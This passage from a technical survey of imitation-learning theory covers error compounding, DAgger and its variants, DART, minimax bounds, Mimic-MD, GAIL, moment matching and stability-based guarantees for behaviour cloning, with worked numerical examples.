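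Here ε_class is the average extra cost of the best policy in the set, compared with the lowest-cost action in each state. The factor μ is gone because the algorithm measures the cost of mistakes directly. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) instead compares the policies with the expert's own choices. ε_class is then negative if some policy in the set improves on the expert in the states the algorithm visits, so the learner can outperform the expert. DAgger is the special case in which the cost of each step is the distance from the expert's action.

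AggreVaTe needs to observe costs, and it gets one data point from each run, while DAgger gets H. The 2014 paper therefore suggests starting with DAgger and using AggreVaTe to refine the result.

### Experts outside the policy set

AggreVaTe evaluates an action on the assumption that the expert will take over next. This is a mistake if the learner can't do what the expert does. Suppose a goal can be reached by a long, safe road or by a short, narrow one between two cliffs. The expert can stay on the short road, but no policy in the learner's set can. The expert's future costs favour the short road, so the learner takes it and falls.

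Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, prove that this problem affects every no-regret method of this kind; "agnostic" means that the expert may lie outside the policy set. Their example can be described as a ski run with two available policies. One takes an easy route at the top and has a total cost of 1. The other follows the expert onto a fast slope that it cannot ski, and has a total cost of H − 1. The policies differ only at the top, where the second agrees with the expert, so the second has the lower loss in every round, whichever policy collected the data. Any no-regret algorithm must therefore end up choosing the second policy almost always. With H = 100, that policy's total cost is 99 instead of 1. The result holds whether the loss counts disagreements with the expert or measures the expert's future costs.

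DAgger can also settle on the wrong policy if, by chance, its initial demonstrations are unrepresentative. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, construct a task with three left-or-right decisions and two policies, "always left" and "always right". The expert goes left at every junction unless a chance slip at the first, which occurs in one run in four, sends it to the right-hand side, where it keeps right. "Always left" is wrong in a sixth of the states it visits and "always right" in a third. If more than three-quarters of the initial demonstrations contain the slip, DAgger begins with "always right". That policy visits only the right-hand side and collects two "right" labels for every "left", so retraining never changes it. Its later regret is zero because it is the better of the two policies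 on those states. Given enough demonstrations, behaviour cloning finds "always left".

These examples use tiny policy sets. In 100 random grid mazes, Laskey and colleagues found that labelling the learner's own states helped a linear classifier a lot but made almost no difference to deep decision trees, which could represent the expert. These results suggest that DAgger helps most when the policy class cannot represent the expert, although its guarantee is weakest in that case.

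Li and Zhang improve the regret term. A loss that counts wrong choices among discrete actions is not strongly convex, so follow-the-leader may jump between policies, as it did between A and B. Their algorithm, MFTPL-P, trains several policies in each round, each on the collected data plus a small random batch of states with random labels. It then acts with a mixture of these policies, which changes less from round to round because it averages over the random batches. The method works for any finite policy set, but it requires a source of sample states that covers every state any of the policies might reach. The number of labels needed to bring the regret part of the bound below ε grows as μ²H²/ε², compared with H⁴/ε² in their bound for behaviour cloning.

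A simpler variant, Bootstrap-DAgger, trains each policy on a random resample of the data and needs no extra states. With five policies, it beat DAgger in most of the simulated locomotion tests. On two of the tasks, Li and Zhang also trained a single policy on the data the five had collected. It did about as well as the five together, so the advantage came from the states they visited. ε̂_N still depends on those states, which Li and Zhang leave as an open problem.

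### The burden on human labellers

The theorems assume that the expert can name the right action in any state. A program can do this easily, but a person often cannot when the machine does not respond to their commands. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, used DAgger to teach a 420-gram drone to fly between trees. The pilot tended to turn too hard because he could not see the effect of his commands, so the researchers drew a line on the video showing where each command would have sent the drone. He also reacted late to the drone's movements, so they let him label the video at a third of its normal speed. He could take over to prevent crashes, which kept the most dangerous states out of the data.

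After three rounds in a park, the drone flew about 50 metres between failures, compared with more than 220 for the pilot. Branches and leaves that were hard to see caused 32% of the failures. Another 29% were caused by trees outside the camera's narrow field of view, which more labels would not have widened.

Laskey and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision. Ten people taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Everyone gave 20 demonstrations by remote control, then 40 more either in the same way or by marking corrections on half-speed video of the robot's attempts. Policies trained with remote control succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 40% for those trained with corrections. When five participants tried to reproduce their own remote-control movements in the labelling interface, the correlation between their labels and the original movements was 0.60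 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation. Prediction error on held-out runs was also higher with corrections, at 3.4 millimetres against 2.1. Inconsistent labels may explain this, but the robot's failed attempts also contained harder states, and the study does not separate the two effects.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the human decide when to take control. The learner drives until the human sees danger, takes the wheel and steers back to safety. The algorithm records labels only during these recoveries. In a simulated test of weaving between parked cars, this method learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the human's share of control fell. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human's labels got worse once the car responded less to the wheel. Recording only the recoveries weakens the link to the theorem, since the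 data leave out the states the learner passes through before the human steps in.

In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) still call corrections burdensome. They propose executing a blend of the human's command and the policy's during each correction. With experienced operators, success on two real tasks was at least 30 percentage points higher than with HG-DAgger. Fourteen novices collected data faster this way but did not report finding it easier, and their data improved the policies less.

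Whether interaction is worthwhile depends partly on how one counts the effort. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* analyses the variant STAGGER, which requests one expert label per run, at a random state. If the set contains B policies, including a deterministic expert, N labels limit the execution error to μH(ln B + 2 ln(1/δ))/N with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million policies, H = 100 and μ = 1, about 2,000 labels guarantee an error of at most 1 with 95% confidence. If a label takes C times as much effort as one recorded step of an ordinary demonstration, this guarantee beats that of behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss when C is well below R/μ, where R is again the largest possible cost of a run. On the ridge, R and μ are equal, so a label would have to take less effort than a recorded step, but the analysis assumes that it never does.

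### DART: disturbing the expert

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) collects examples of recovery without letting the learner control the robot. The expert controls it while software adds random disturbances to the commands. The expert has to correct the resulting deviations, and the data record the actions the expert intended. Laskey and colleagues split the learner's error into the on-expert error and the shift, as in the sum at the start, and try to reduce only the shift.

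The disturbances should resemble the mistakes the learner will make. DART therefore trains a policy on the first demonstrations and measures how its actions differ from the expert's. If the steering is typically two degrees off, DART adds noise of about two degrees to the next batch of demonstrations. With several controls, it also matches the correlations between their errors. An optional factor scales the noise up, because the learner's error is usually larger on its own states than on the expert's.

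For losses between 0 and 1, the learner's total error on its own runs differs from its total error on the disturbed expert's runs by at most H√(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between the two distributions over runs. Without noise, D is infinite if the learner does something that a deterministic expert never would. The comparison with behaviour cloning proves only that Gaussian noise makes D finite, and the bound may still be too large to be informative.

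DART matched DAgger on four simulated locomotion tasks. On the hardest, a humanoid, it needed a third of DAgger's computing time. The disturbances lowered the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas the policies that DAgger ran scored over 80% below the expert. Four people also trained a Toyota robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard, with 40 demonstrations per method. The success rate was 49% with behaviour cloning and 79% with DART. Doubling the noise scale reduced DART's success rate to 72%, perhaps because the disturbances had become too strong for the operators. The theory assumes that noise does not change how the expert behaves. The method also needs an expert who can recover from disturbances, and on the ridge a disturbance could push the expert over the edge.

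## 2016–2021: Limits of finite demonstrations and the value of access to the environment

The guarantees for behaviour cloning and DAgger start from a given error ε and bound its effect over a whole task. They don't show how small n demonstrations can make ε, or whether a different learner could do better with the same data. In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues asked how well any learner can do with n demonstrations. They used a *minimax* standard, under which the best learner is the one whose result on its worst task is least bad. That result depends on both sources of error, because n limits how small the on-expert error can be and the task determines how much covariate shift magnifies it.

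They studied *tabular* problems, which have a finite number of states, written |S|, and no similarities between states that a learner could exploit. The expert may follow a different rule at every step. The learner therefore must learn separately what the expert does in each state at each step.

### What n demonstrations can teach

If the expert is deterministic, a single visit to a state at a given step shows which action the expert takes there. Behaviour cloning copies that action, so its training error is zero and its error on the expert's state distribution is entirely generalisation gap. The learner can make mistakes only in states that no demonstration visited at that step.

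Suppose the expert is in a particular state at step h with probability p. All n demonstrations miss that state with probability (1 − p)^n, so it adds at most p(1 − p)^n to the expected error. This bound is small for common states, which are almost certain to appear in the demonstrations, and for extremely rare ones, which the expert seldom visits. It is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 0.37/n. Summing over |S| states, the expected error under the expert's state distribution is at most about 0.37|S|/n. Multiplying by the classical amplification factor H² gives an execution error of order |S|H²/n.

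This two-step calculation makes an expert who acts at random look much harder to imitate than it is. The supervised learning error in the estimated action probabilities shrinks only as √(|A|/n), where |A| is the number of actions, even if there is just one state. Rajaraman and colleagues instead treat the expert as if it drew an action for every state and step in advance and wrote them all in a table. A policy that follows the table does as well as the expert on average. The learner knows the table's entry wherever a demonstration has passed, so it loses nothing until it reaches an unseen state. The chance of that is at most |S|H ln n/n per run, and the loss is at most H. A learner that copies the recorded proportions of actions does as well as this one on average, so its execution error is at most |S|H² ln n/n.

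### Why no learner can do better

The matching lower bound uses a task like a drive with one common situation, 100 rare ones and a ditch. At each step, the car meets a situation drawn afresh from the same list. The right action takes it to the next draw, and any other action puts it in the ditch, where it stays until the end at a loss of 1 per step. The task's designer picks the right actions at random, separately for each situation and step, so knowing one doesn't help predict another.

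Each rare situation has probability 1/(n + 1), the worst value from the calculation above. With n = 9,999, the car meets some rare situation in 1% of steps, and the demonstrations have missed about 37% of the combinations of rare situation and step. The learner therefore has to guess in 0.37% of steps, and with two actions to choose from, it guesses wrong half the time. Over 100 steps it loses 8.8 of them on average, and over 200 steps it loses 33, nearly four times as many.

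No algorithm can avoid these guesses, so the extra factor of H is inherent to the problem in the worst case. Ross and Bagnell's bound had left this question open. Behaviour cloning is optimal up to a constant for deterministic experts.

The bound also holds if the learner can act in the environment for n runs and ask the expert for the right action in every state it reaches. If it departs from the expert's advice, it lands in the ditch and learns nothing more from that run. Its best plan is to always follow the advice, which gives it the same data as n ordinary demonstrations. So DAgger has no advantage over behaviour cloning in the worst case.

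On most roads, drivers can recover from mistakes more easily than this. In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) repeated the analysis for recoverable tasks, where a wrong action loses at most μ in reward if the expert then takes over. In these tasks, a learner that can query the expert achieves an execution error of order μ|S|H/n, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Like DAgger, the learner updates its policy repeatedly, here after every run. Because the policy set contains the expert, only the regret remains, and a mixture of the n policies has an error of about |S|/n on the states it visits.

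Without interaction, recoverability does not help in the worst case. Suppose only one of at least H actions gets the car out of the ditch. The expert would know which one to use, so μ can be as low as 1. But the demonstrations never show the ditch, so the learner has a substantial chance of not finding the way out. Its execution error is still of order |S|H²/n. With 100 states, 100 steps, a million runs and all constants set to 1, this gives an error of 1, compared with 0.01 for the learner that can query the expert.

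The quadratic growth also depends on the expert having a separate rule for every step. Rajaraman and colleagues consider experts who choose actions by a linear rule on d features of the state and action. If the rule changes at every step, their bound for imitation from demonstrations is of order dH²/n, up to logarithms. If one rule covers the whole task, each demonstration supplies H examples of it, and the bound falls to dH/n. Sharing a policy across steps also matters for Foster and colleagues' 2024 results, which have no horizon penalty.

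### Simulating the expert

Suppose the learner also knows the *dynamics*, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and action. An accurate driving simulator would provide these probabilities. The learner still has only n demonstrations, cannot query the expert and never observes a cost.

It could look for a policy whose simulated drives visit each state as often as the expert's recorded drives do. With n recordings, the estimate of the expert's state frequencies at each step has a total error of about √(|S|/n), so the execution error is of order H√(|S|/n), which is linear in H. The disadvantage is slow learning, because four times as many demonstrations halve this bound but cut the bound for behaviour cloning to a quarter.

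*Mimic-MD*, the algorithm that Rajaraman and colleagues proposed in 2020 for deterministic experts, combines copying with matching:

1. It splits the demonstrations into two halves and copies the expert in every state and step that appears in the first half.
2. In these known states, the simulator can generate as many expert drives as needed, so the learner can calculate their frequencies without further recordings.
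3. From the second half, it estimates how often the expert is in each state after leaving the known ones.
4. Among the policies that copy the expert in the known states, it chooses the one whose simulated drives best match those estimates.

The gain comes from having little left to estimate. The probability that the expert has left the known states by step h is at most about |S|h/n. Estimating frequencies within that share of demonstrations has an error of about √(|S|/n) × √(|S|h/n) = |S|√h/n. Summing over H steps gives a bound of order |S|H^(3/2)/n.

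The following values are for 100 states and 100 steps, with all constants set to 1.

| Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning, \|S\|H²/n | Matching all states, H√(\|S\|/n) | Mimic-MD, \|S\|H^(3/2)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Mimic-MD reduces the effect of the shift. With a simulator, the learner can plan a way back to where the expert would be, so a mistake at one step need not lead to more errors later in the drive. Mimic-MD does not reduce the on-expert error, because the learner still doesn't know what the expert would do in an unseen state.

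Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, showed that Mimic-MD can run in polynomial time and that no learner can improve on the factor H^(3/2) when there are three or more states, even with known dynamics. In their simplest example, the expert has a chance of about 1/n at each step of being at a junction, where it turns left or right, and its choice can differ from step to step. The left road costs 1 at every later step and the right road costs nothing. The demonstrations miss the junction at a constant fraction of the steps, so many of the expert's choices remain unknown. These unknowns partly cancel, like coin tosses, so after h steps the uncertainty about the expert's chance of being on the left road is about √h/n instead of h/n. Summing over all steps gives H^(3/2)/n. A learner that could imitate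 this expert more closely could also estimate the expert's total cost more closely, which the missing data rule out.

The example becomes easier if the learner knows that the expert is optimal, since an optimal expert would always take the free road. Under this assumption, Rajaraman and colleagues found an algorithm for this task whose error grows almost linearly with H, even if the costs are arranged differently. They left the general case open. If the dynamics are unknown, assuming an optimal expert does not improve the worst case.

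Mimic-MD is also harder to apply outside tabular problems. A car's position is continuous, so the car will practically never return to exactly the same state. The simulator can reproduce the expert only where the learner is certain of the expert's action, and certainty takes more data than usually guessing the action correctly. Rajaraman and colleagues calculated how much of the state space a learner can be certain about when a linear rule on d features separates two actions. If the features are spread evenly over a sphere, the uncertain share is about d^(3/2)/n, up to logarithmic factors, compared with an unseen share of at most about d/n in a tabular problem with d states.

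### Matching states by trial and error

An engineer may not know the dynamics but may be able to let the learner drive. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, uses these trial drives to bring the learner's states and actions closer to the expert's. It alternately trains the learner and a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from those in the demonstrations. The learner then uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, to find actions that the discriminator rates as expert-like. GAIL needs access to the environment, but it needs nothing more from the expert after the demonstrations are recorded.

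With an ideal discriminator, this procedure minimises the difference between the learner's and the expert's distributions over state-action pairs, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The expected cost of a run is H times the average cost of its pairs. If the two distributions are close, their average costs are also close, and the difference is multiplied only by H over a run. The learner's distribution already includes the effect of covariate shift, so the bound needs no further factor to account for it.

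In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) compared GAIL with behaviour cloning on endless tasks in which each step counts slightly less than the last. H here stands for the total weight of all the steps. For costs of at most 1 per step, their bound for behaviour cloning is 2√2 H²√ε, where ε measures the difference between the expert's and learner's action probabilities on the expert's states. For GAIL, the bound is of order H√ε, but ε now measures the difference between their distributions over state-action pairs. They caution that the linear dependence on H does not make GAIL better overall.

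A limited number of recordings adds a new generalisation error, this time in the discriminator. If the discriminator is too flexible, it can tell the learner from the expert by accidental details of the recorded pairs. A very simple one may miss real differences: a discriminator that gives every pair the same score finds no difference between any two drivers. Xu and colleagues express the trade-off in a bound of the form

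execution error ≤ c × H × (approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error)

The approximation error is the smallest mismatch with the recorded data that any policy in the set can achieve. The estimation error grows with the complexity of the discriminators and shrinks with the number m of recorded state-action pairs. The optimisation error arises when training stops short of the best match. The coefficient c reflects how easily the discriminators can be combined to represent the true cost, and a richer set of discriminators makes c smaller. Part of the estimation error does not depend on the discriminators' complexity and equals 12√(ln(2/δ)/m) for scores between −1 and 1. With H = 100 and 95% confidence, reducing this part alone to 1/H requires about 5.3 million pairs.

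In three simulated locomotion tasks with only three demonstrations each, behaviour cloning fell behind GAIL as the effective horizon grew. With many demonstrations, behaviour cloning was competitive again, as the slower learning rate of state matching would suggest. Xu and colleagues also penalised sharp changes in the discriminator's score between similar state-action pairs, and a moderate penalty worked better than none or a very large one.

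Rajaraman and colleagues object that this analysis of GAIL implicitly assumes known dynamics. In practice, the learner has to estimate its own state frequencies from trial drives, so it needs enough drives as well as enough demonstrations. The theorem also requires some combination of discriminators to represent the true cost. Viano and colleagues proved in 2026 that knowing a set of candidate costs that includes the true one is not enough for efficient learning, even if the task has only two steps and the learner can query the expert.

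### Moment matching

Swamy and colleagues put behaviour cloning, GAIL and DAgger into one framework. A *moment* is the average of some function of states and actions, such as the average time a car spends on the verge. If the learner matches the expert on every moment in a set that includes the true cost, it performs equally well, even though nobody has told it what the cost is. Training becomes a game in which an adversary picks the function that most clearly separates the two drivers and the learner changes its policy to reduce the difference. If ε is the largest remaining difference per step, on a suitable scale, the execution error depends on the kind of function the adversary may use:

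| Functions compared | Access beyond demonstrations | Order of the bound | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each step | Trial drives | εH | GAIL |
| Learner's future costs, on the expert's states | None | εH² | Behaviour cloning |
| Expert's future costs, on the learner's states | Trial drives and an expert who answers queries | εμH | DAgger, AggreVaTe |

For the two methods without expert queries, the lower bounds have the same order as the upper bounds, so a better way of playing the game cannot improve them. But the values of ε in the table measure different things. In the earlier example of the junction with a wrong road, the on-expert error is 0.1% over 100 steps, and multiplying by H² gives 10. An adversary that compares the costs of single steps detects that the learner spends 9.9% of its time on the wrong road, and multiplying by H gives 9.9. The policy and its execution error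 are the same in both calculations. Matching step costs has a better bound because it is a stricter test, and the learner benefits only if it can reduce the larger ε.

Matching the expert's step costs can be a much harder optimisation problem than behaviour cloning. Swamy and colleagues describe a tree in which every action leads to a new branch. A learner that matches costs has to choose a whole path at once, and with two actions and 100 steps there are about 10³⁰ paths. Behaviour cloning can take the expert's position at each level as given and choose between two branches, which makes 200 options in all.

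Unrecoverable mistakes also remain a problem. Swamy and colleagues show that if the expert cannot recover, an error rate of κ in a single state can cause an execution error of order κH². The error rate would have to shrink in proportion to 1/H to keep the growth linear. Spencer and colleagues give misspecified examples in which methods that match the expert's states keep the growth linear if recovery takes one step. If recovery takes k steps, the error of these methods can grow as H²ε, while DAgger's grows as kHε.

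The choice of moments can also determine whether imitation succeeds. In a toy task, an expert flies a drone through a forest, passing trees sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. DAgger with an average-action loss learns to fly straight into the first tree, even with the expert's corrections. Swamy and colleagues' interactive algorithm, DAeQuIL, gets through the forest when its moments reward swerving in either direction.

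### Extra data from a worse driver

Trial drives may be dangerous, but there may be old recordings of mediocre drivers on the same roads. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) introduces MILO, an algorithm that uses such recordings to fit a dynamics model, which predicts the next state. MILO then performs adversarial matching inside the model, with no further access to the expert or the environment. A penalty discourages the learner from entering states where the model is unreliable. In practice, MILO trains several neural networks as models and bases the penalty on how much their predictions disagree.

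With high probability, the execution error is at most

2H√(ln(2|F|/δ)/(2m)) + 8H² × (average model uncertainty on the expert's state-action pairs)

Here F is the set of discriminators and m is again the number of recorded expert pairs. The part of the bound that depends on expert data grows linearly with H. The quadratic factor now multiplies the model's error, which can be reduced with data that is easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Even so, with H = 100, the average uncertainty has to be below 1 in 80,000 to bring the second part of the bound under 1.

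The old recordings must include what the expert does, but they do not have to cover every state. Chang and colleagues measure this coverage with a coefficient C, the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of a pair's frequency under the expert to its frequency in the old recordings. In tabular problems, the leading part of the model-error term is proportional to √(C/n₀), where n₀ is the number of recorded transitions. If the expert uses a manoeuvre in 1% of steps and the other drivers use it in 0.01%, C is at least 100, and the learner may need 100 times as many recorded transitions as with C = 1. If the other drivers never use it, C is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

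Chang and colleagues tested MILO on five simulated locomotion tasks, with a million transitions from policies that scored between 25% and 66% of the expert's performance. They used very little expert data because behaviour cloning can solve these tasks from a single full demonstration. MILO came close to the expert on three of the five tasks and beat behaviour cloning on all of them. The results depended heavily on the quality of the extra data. With data from policies about half as good, the simulated ant still reached 99% of the expert's score, but the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, fell from 96% to 1%. With data from random policies, no average score exceeded 42% of the expert's.

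## 2021–2025: Stability as a limit on distribution shift

The lower bounds for imitation from demonstrations rely on mistakes from which the learner cannot recover, such as driving into the ditch. In many physical systems, small mistakes can be corrected. When a driver keeps steering towards the centre of the lane, a small deviation mostly disappears within a second or two. Control theorists call this stability, and from 2021 several groups used it to limit how far a learner can drift from the expert's states.

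This work concerns *continuous control*, where states and actions are lists of real numbers, such as positions, speeds and steering angles. Each action uₜ takes the system from state sₜ to sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ), where f describes the dynamics. Researchers measure error as the distance between the paths the learner and the expert take from the same starting state, and they bound how large that distance gets.

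### Errors that fade and errors that grow

Let e(t) be the gap between the learner's car and the expert's car at step t. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing gap by a and adds a new error δ:

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + δ, with e(0) = 0

For a ≠ 1, the solution is e(t) = δ(1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a).

| Steps | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5δ | 10δ | 15.9δ |
| 50 | 9.9δ | 50δ | 1,164δ |
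| 100 | 10.0δ | 100δ | 137,796δ |

With a = 0.9, the gap never exceeds 10δ, because at that size each step removes δ and adds δ. With a = 1.1, the gap passes 1,000δ at step 49. If δ is one millimetre, the gap after 100 steps is one centimetre with a = 0.9 and 138 metres with a = 1.1.

*Incremental stability* extends the first case to systems with many dimensions. Take two runs under the same policy, one from s₀ and the other from s₀′, and add a small extra input δₖ to the action at each step k of the second run. The system is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants C, G and ρ < 1 such that, at every step t,

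‖sₜ − sₜ′‖ ≤ C ρᵗ ‖s₀ − s₀′‖ + G × max ‖δₖ‖

where the maximum covers the steps before t. The first term makes the effect of different starting points fade, and the second keeps the effect of the extra inputs in proportion to their size. In the one-dimensional example, ρ = a = 0.9 and G = 1/(1 − a) = 10. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, use a local version of this formula, which only has to hold for small deviations.

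If the formula holds for the learner's policy, it gives a guarantee for imitation. The expert's path is the path the learner would follow if someone added the correction π*(s) − π̂(s) to its action at every step. The two paths are therefore two runs of the learner's policy from the same start, one with extra inputs and one without, so

largest gap between the paths ≤ G × largest difference between the two policies' actions on the expert's states

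The right-hand side involves only the expert's states, and G does not depend on H. A similar bound holds for averages if every error shrinks by a factor a < 1 per step. An error of δ then adds at most δ + aδ + a²δ + … = δ/(1 − a) to the sum of all later gaps, however long the run lasts, so the average gap is at most G = 1/(1 − a) times the on-expert error. If the cost of a step changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the execution error for the whole run is at most G × H times the on-expert error. The factor of H comes from summing over the steps, and the second factor of H in the classical bound does not appear.

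Stability does not reduce a policy's error on the states the expert visits. For example, a driving policy can be stable even if it steers every car to the same spot on the roadside.

### Stable environment, stable expert, stable learner

The guarantee requires a stable learner, but many papers assume a stable environment or a stable expert instead. To see the difference in one dimension, let sₜ be the distance from the lane centre, with dynamics sₜ₊₁ = A·sₜ + uₜ. Each step multiplies this distance by A − K if a driver steers with uₜ = −K·sₜ, and by A if nobody steers.

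| Example | Nobody steers | Expert steers | Learner steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable environment, stable learner | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Unstable environment, unstable learner | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Stable environment, unstable learner | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

In the second example, the learner corrects too weakly. Its action differs from the expert's by 0.2 × s, so if the expert stays within a centimetre of the centre, the on-expert error is at most two millimetres. But when the learner starts one centimetre from the centre and drives by itself, it is more than a metre away after 50 steps. The third learner does the same in an environment where a car without a driver would drift back to the centre.

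If the expert is stable, the gap between its path and the learner's is at most G times the largest difference between their actions on the *learner's* states. This is because the learner's path is the one the expert would produce if something disturbed its actions by π̂(s) − π*(s). Demonstrations do not contain those states. The two versions of the performance difference lemma involve the same choice between measuring error on the learner's states and on the expert's. Simchowitz and colleagues proved in 2025 that even when the environment and the expert are both stable, a small error on the demonstrations does not, in general, ensure a small gap.

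### Requiring the learner to be stable

One solution is to search only among policies that keep the system stable. Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, analysed this approach for known dynamics. They wanted to know how the number of demonstrations depends on the expert's stability, so they used a definition that allows for different degrees of it. For two runs from the same start, with gaps and extra inputs below 1, it requires

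Σₜ ‖sₜ − sₜ′‖ᵇ ≤ G × Σₜ ‖δₜ‖, for some exponent b ≥ 1

Systems in which gaps shrink exponentially have b = 1. With a larger b, the pull towards the expert's path can weaken as the gap closes. In one of their examples with b = 2, a deviation of 1 shrinks by 15% in a step, but a deviation of 0.01 shrinks by only 0.3%. A constant action error of 0.01 then leaves the system about 0.1 away from its target, ten times the error.

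Tu and colleagues bound the two sources of error in turn. Supervised learning theory limits the on-expert error, summed over a run, to about H^(1−1/b) × √(q/n), where q is the number of parameters in the policy. Stability then converts a total on-expert error of E, when E is below 1, into a total gap of about H^(1−1/b) × E^(1/b). Combining the two gives the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total difference between the learner's and expert's actions, along the learner's own run, below ε:

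| Exponent b | Demonstrations, up to constants | Increase when ε halves | Increase when H doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q/ε² | 4 times | none |
| 1.25 | qH^0.9/ε^2.5 | 5.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 2 | qH³/ε⁴ | 16 times | 8 times |

The total error over a run need not grow with the run's length, because the theorem assumes that every policy in the set outputs zero at one common resting state. Stable runs settle there, so the learner and expert agree more closely over time. A car following a winding road never settles at such a state, so its total error would keep growing.

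Without the stability requirement, a learner can fit all its demonstrations and still fail badly. For example, suppose each step doubles the first two coordinates of the state unless the controller acts, and the expert brings both to zero in one step. Each run starts with a deviation in the first coordinate with probability 1 − 1/n, or in the second with probability 1/n. There is about a 37% chance that none of the n demonstrations starts with a deviation in the second coordinate. A policy that corrects only the first then fits the data perfectly, and of all the linear policies that do so, it has the smallest weights. Its total on-expert error is 2/n, since the expert's deviations last for one step. In the policy's own runs, however, a deviation in the second coordinate doubles at every step, so the expected total error over H steps is at least 4(2ᴴ − 1)/n. With 1,000 demonstrations and 20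 steps, the on-expert error is 0.002 and the error in the policy's own runs is at least about 4,200.

The stability requirement is hard to enforce in practice. The usual method needs a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance that provably shrinks at every step, and the algorithm has to check that it shrinks throughout a region of states. Tu and colleagues suggest that an explicit constraint may be unnecessary, because policies trained on enough data tend to be stable anyway. They tested CMILe, a constrained version of SMILe, on linear systems and found that the constraint made a small difference when the expert was close to instability and data were scarce. Ordinary behaviour cloning did much worse on the same kind of system. Even with 200 demonstrations, its median final distance from the target was 504, although typical starting coordinates were only a few units in size.

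Their other experiments agree with the theory that less stable experts are harder to copy. When they raised b from 2 to 6 in a ten-dimensional system, using 250 demonstrations of 100 steps, the median distance between the final states of behaviour cloning and the expert rose from 0.34 to 2.07. Adding a penalty for instability reduced these distances to 0.15 and 1.90. The error on the learner's own runs rose almost sevenfold for behaviour cloning but only by about a fifth for DAgger. The bounds do not explain DAgger's advantage, because the bound for CMILe, the interactive method they analysed, is worse than the bound for behaviour cloning.

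Further experiments simulated a four-legged robot walking sideways while random forces pushed it. The expert was less stable at higher speeds. More demonstrations reduced the action error of behaviour cloning at 0.2 metres per second, but not at 0.3 or 0.4. With a version of CMILe that kept all its earlier data, the robot never fell at the two lower speeds. The robot experiments did not enforce the stability constraint, so they test whether less stable experts are harder to copy, but not the guarantee for a constrained learner.

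### Matching the expert's derivatives

*TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the constraint with a change to the training loss. Its method, Taylor series imitation learning, trains the policy to match the expert's derivatives as well as its actions. For the car, the first derivative is how much the expert's steering changes for each centimetre of deviation. The learner in the second row of the stability table had nearly the right actions on the expert's states but the wrong derivative. If a loss that includes derivatives is small, the learner also agrees with the expert in states close to the expert's path.

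The proof starts from a stable expert. The gap is then at most G times the difference between the policies on the learner's states, which nobody has measured. A Taylor expansion expresses that difference in terms of the expert's states:

difference on the learner's states ≤ difference on the expert's states + (difference in derivatives × gap) + terms of order gap²

Although the gap appears on both sides, one can still solve for it. If G = 10, the actions differ by δ on the expert's states and the derivatives differ by 0.02, then, ignoring the squared terms, gap ≤ 10 × (δ + 0.02 × gap), so the gap is at most 12.5δ. If the derivatives differ by 0.2, as in the second row of the table, the inequality gives no limit. It gives one only when the derivatives differ by less than 0.1, which is the same condition that keeps the learner's multiplier below 1 when the expert's is 0.9. Matching derivatives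 is therefore an indirect way of making the learner stable near the expert's path.

The number of derivatives the learner has to match depends on how strongly the expert's system reacts to small action errors. In the theorems of *TaSIL*, an error of δ causes a gap of at most a constant times δ^(1/r), where a larger r means a less stable expert. The learner has to match the first p derivatives, where p is r rounded down. Roughly ε^(−r)/η demonstrations are then enough to keep the gap below ε with probability 1 − η. In the one-dimensional example, r = 1, so the learner needs to match only the first derivative. Making ε ten times smaller takes about ten times as many demonstrations when r = 1 and about a thousand times as many when r = 3.

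If the gap shrinks faster than in proportion to δ, matching the actions alone is enough, so the guarantee covers ordinary behaviour cloning. This case is rare in practice, because a small turn of the steering wheel usually moves the car by a proportional amount at the next step, and later stability cannot undo that first displacement.

None of these rates contains H, because the loss measures the largest error in a run. The generalisation bound assumes a realisable problem and concerns only the expert's states, so researchers can replace that bound without changing the stability argument. Later work on multi-task learning builds on TaSIL in this way. The rates are more informative about growth than about actual sample sizes, since the constant in the underlying learning theorem could be as large as a million. Reducing the failure probability from 10% to 1% also takes ten times as many demonstrations.

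In a ten-dimensional system with adjustable stability, performance began to deteriorate near the thresholds the theory predicts for zero, one and two derivatives. Pfrommer and colleagues also trained four simulated walking or running robots on demonstrations of 300 steps. On all four, behaviour cloning with the first derivative nearly matched or outperformed standard DAgger and DART, without any data from the learner's own states. Adding derivatives also improved DAgger and DART.

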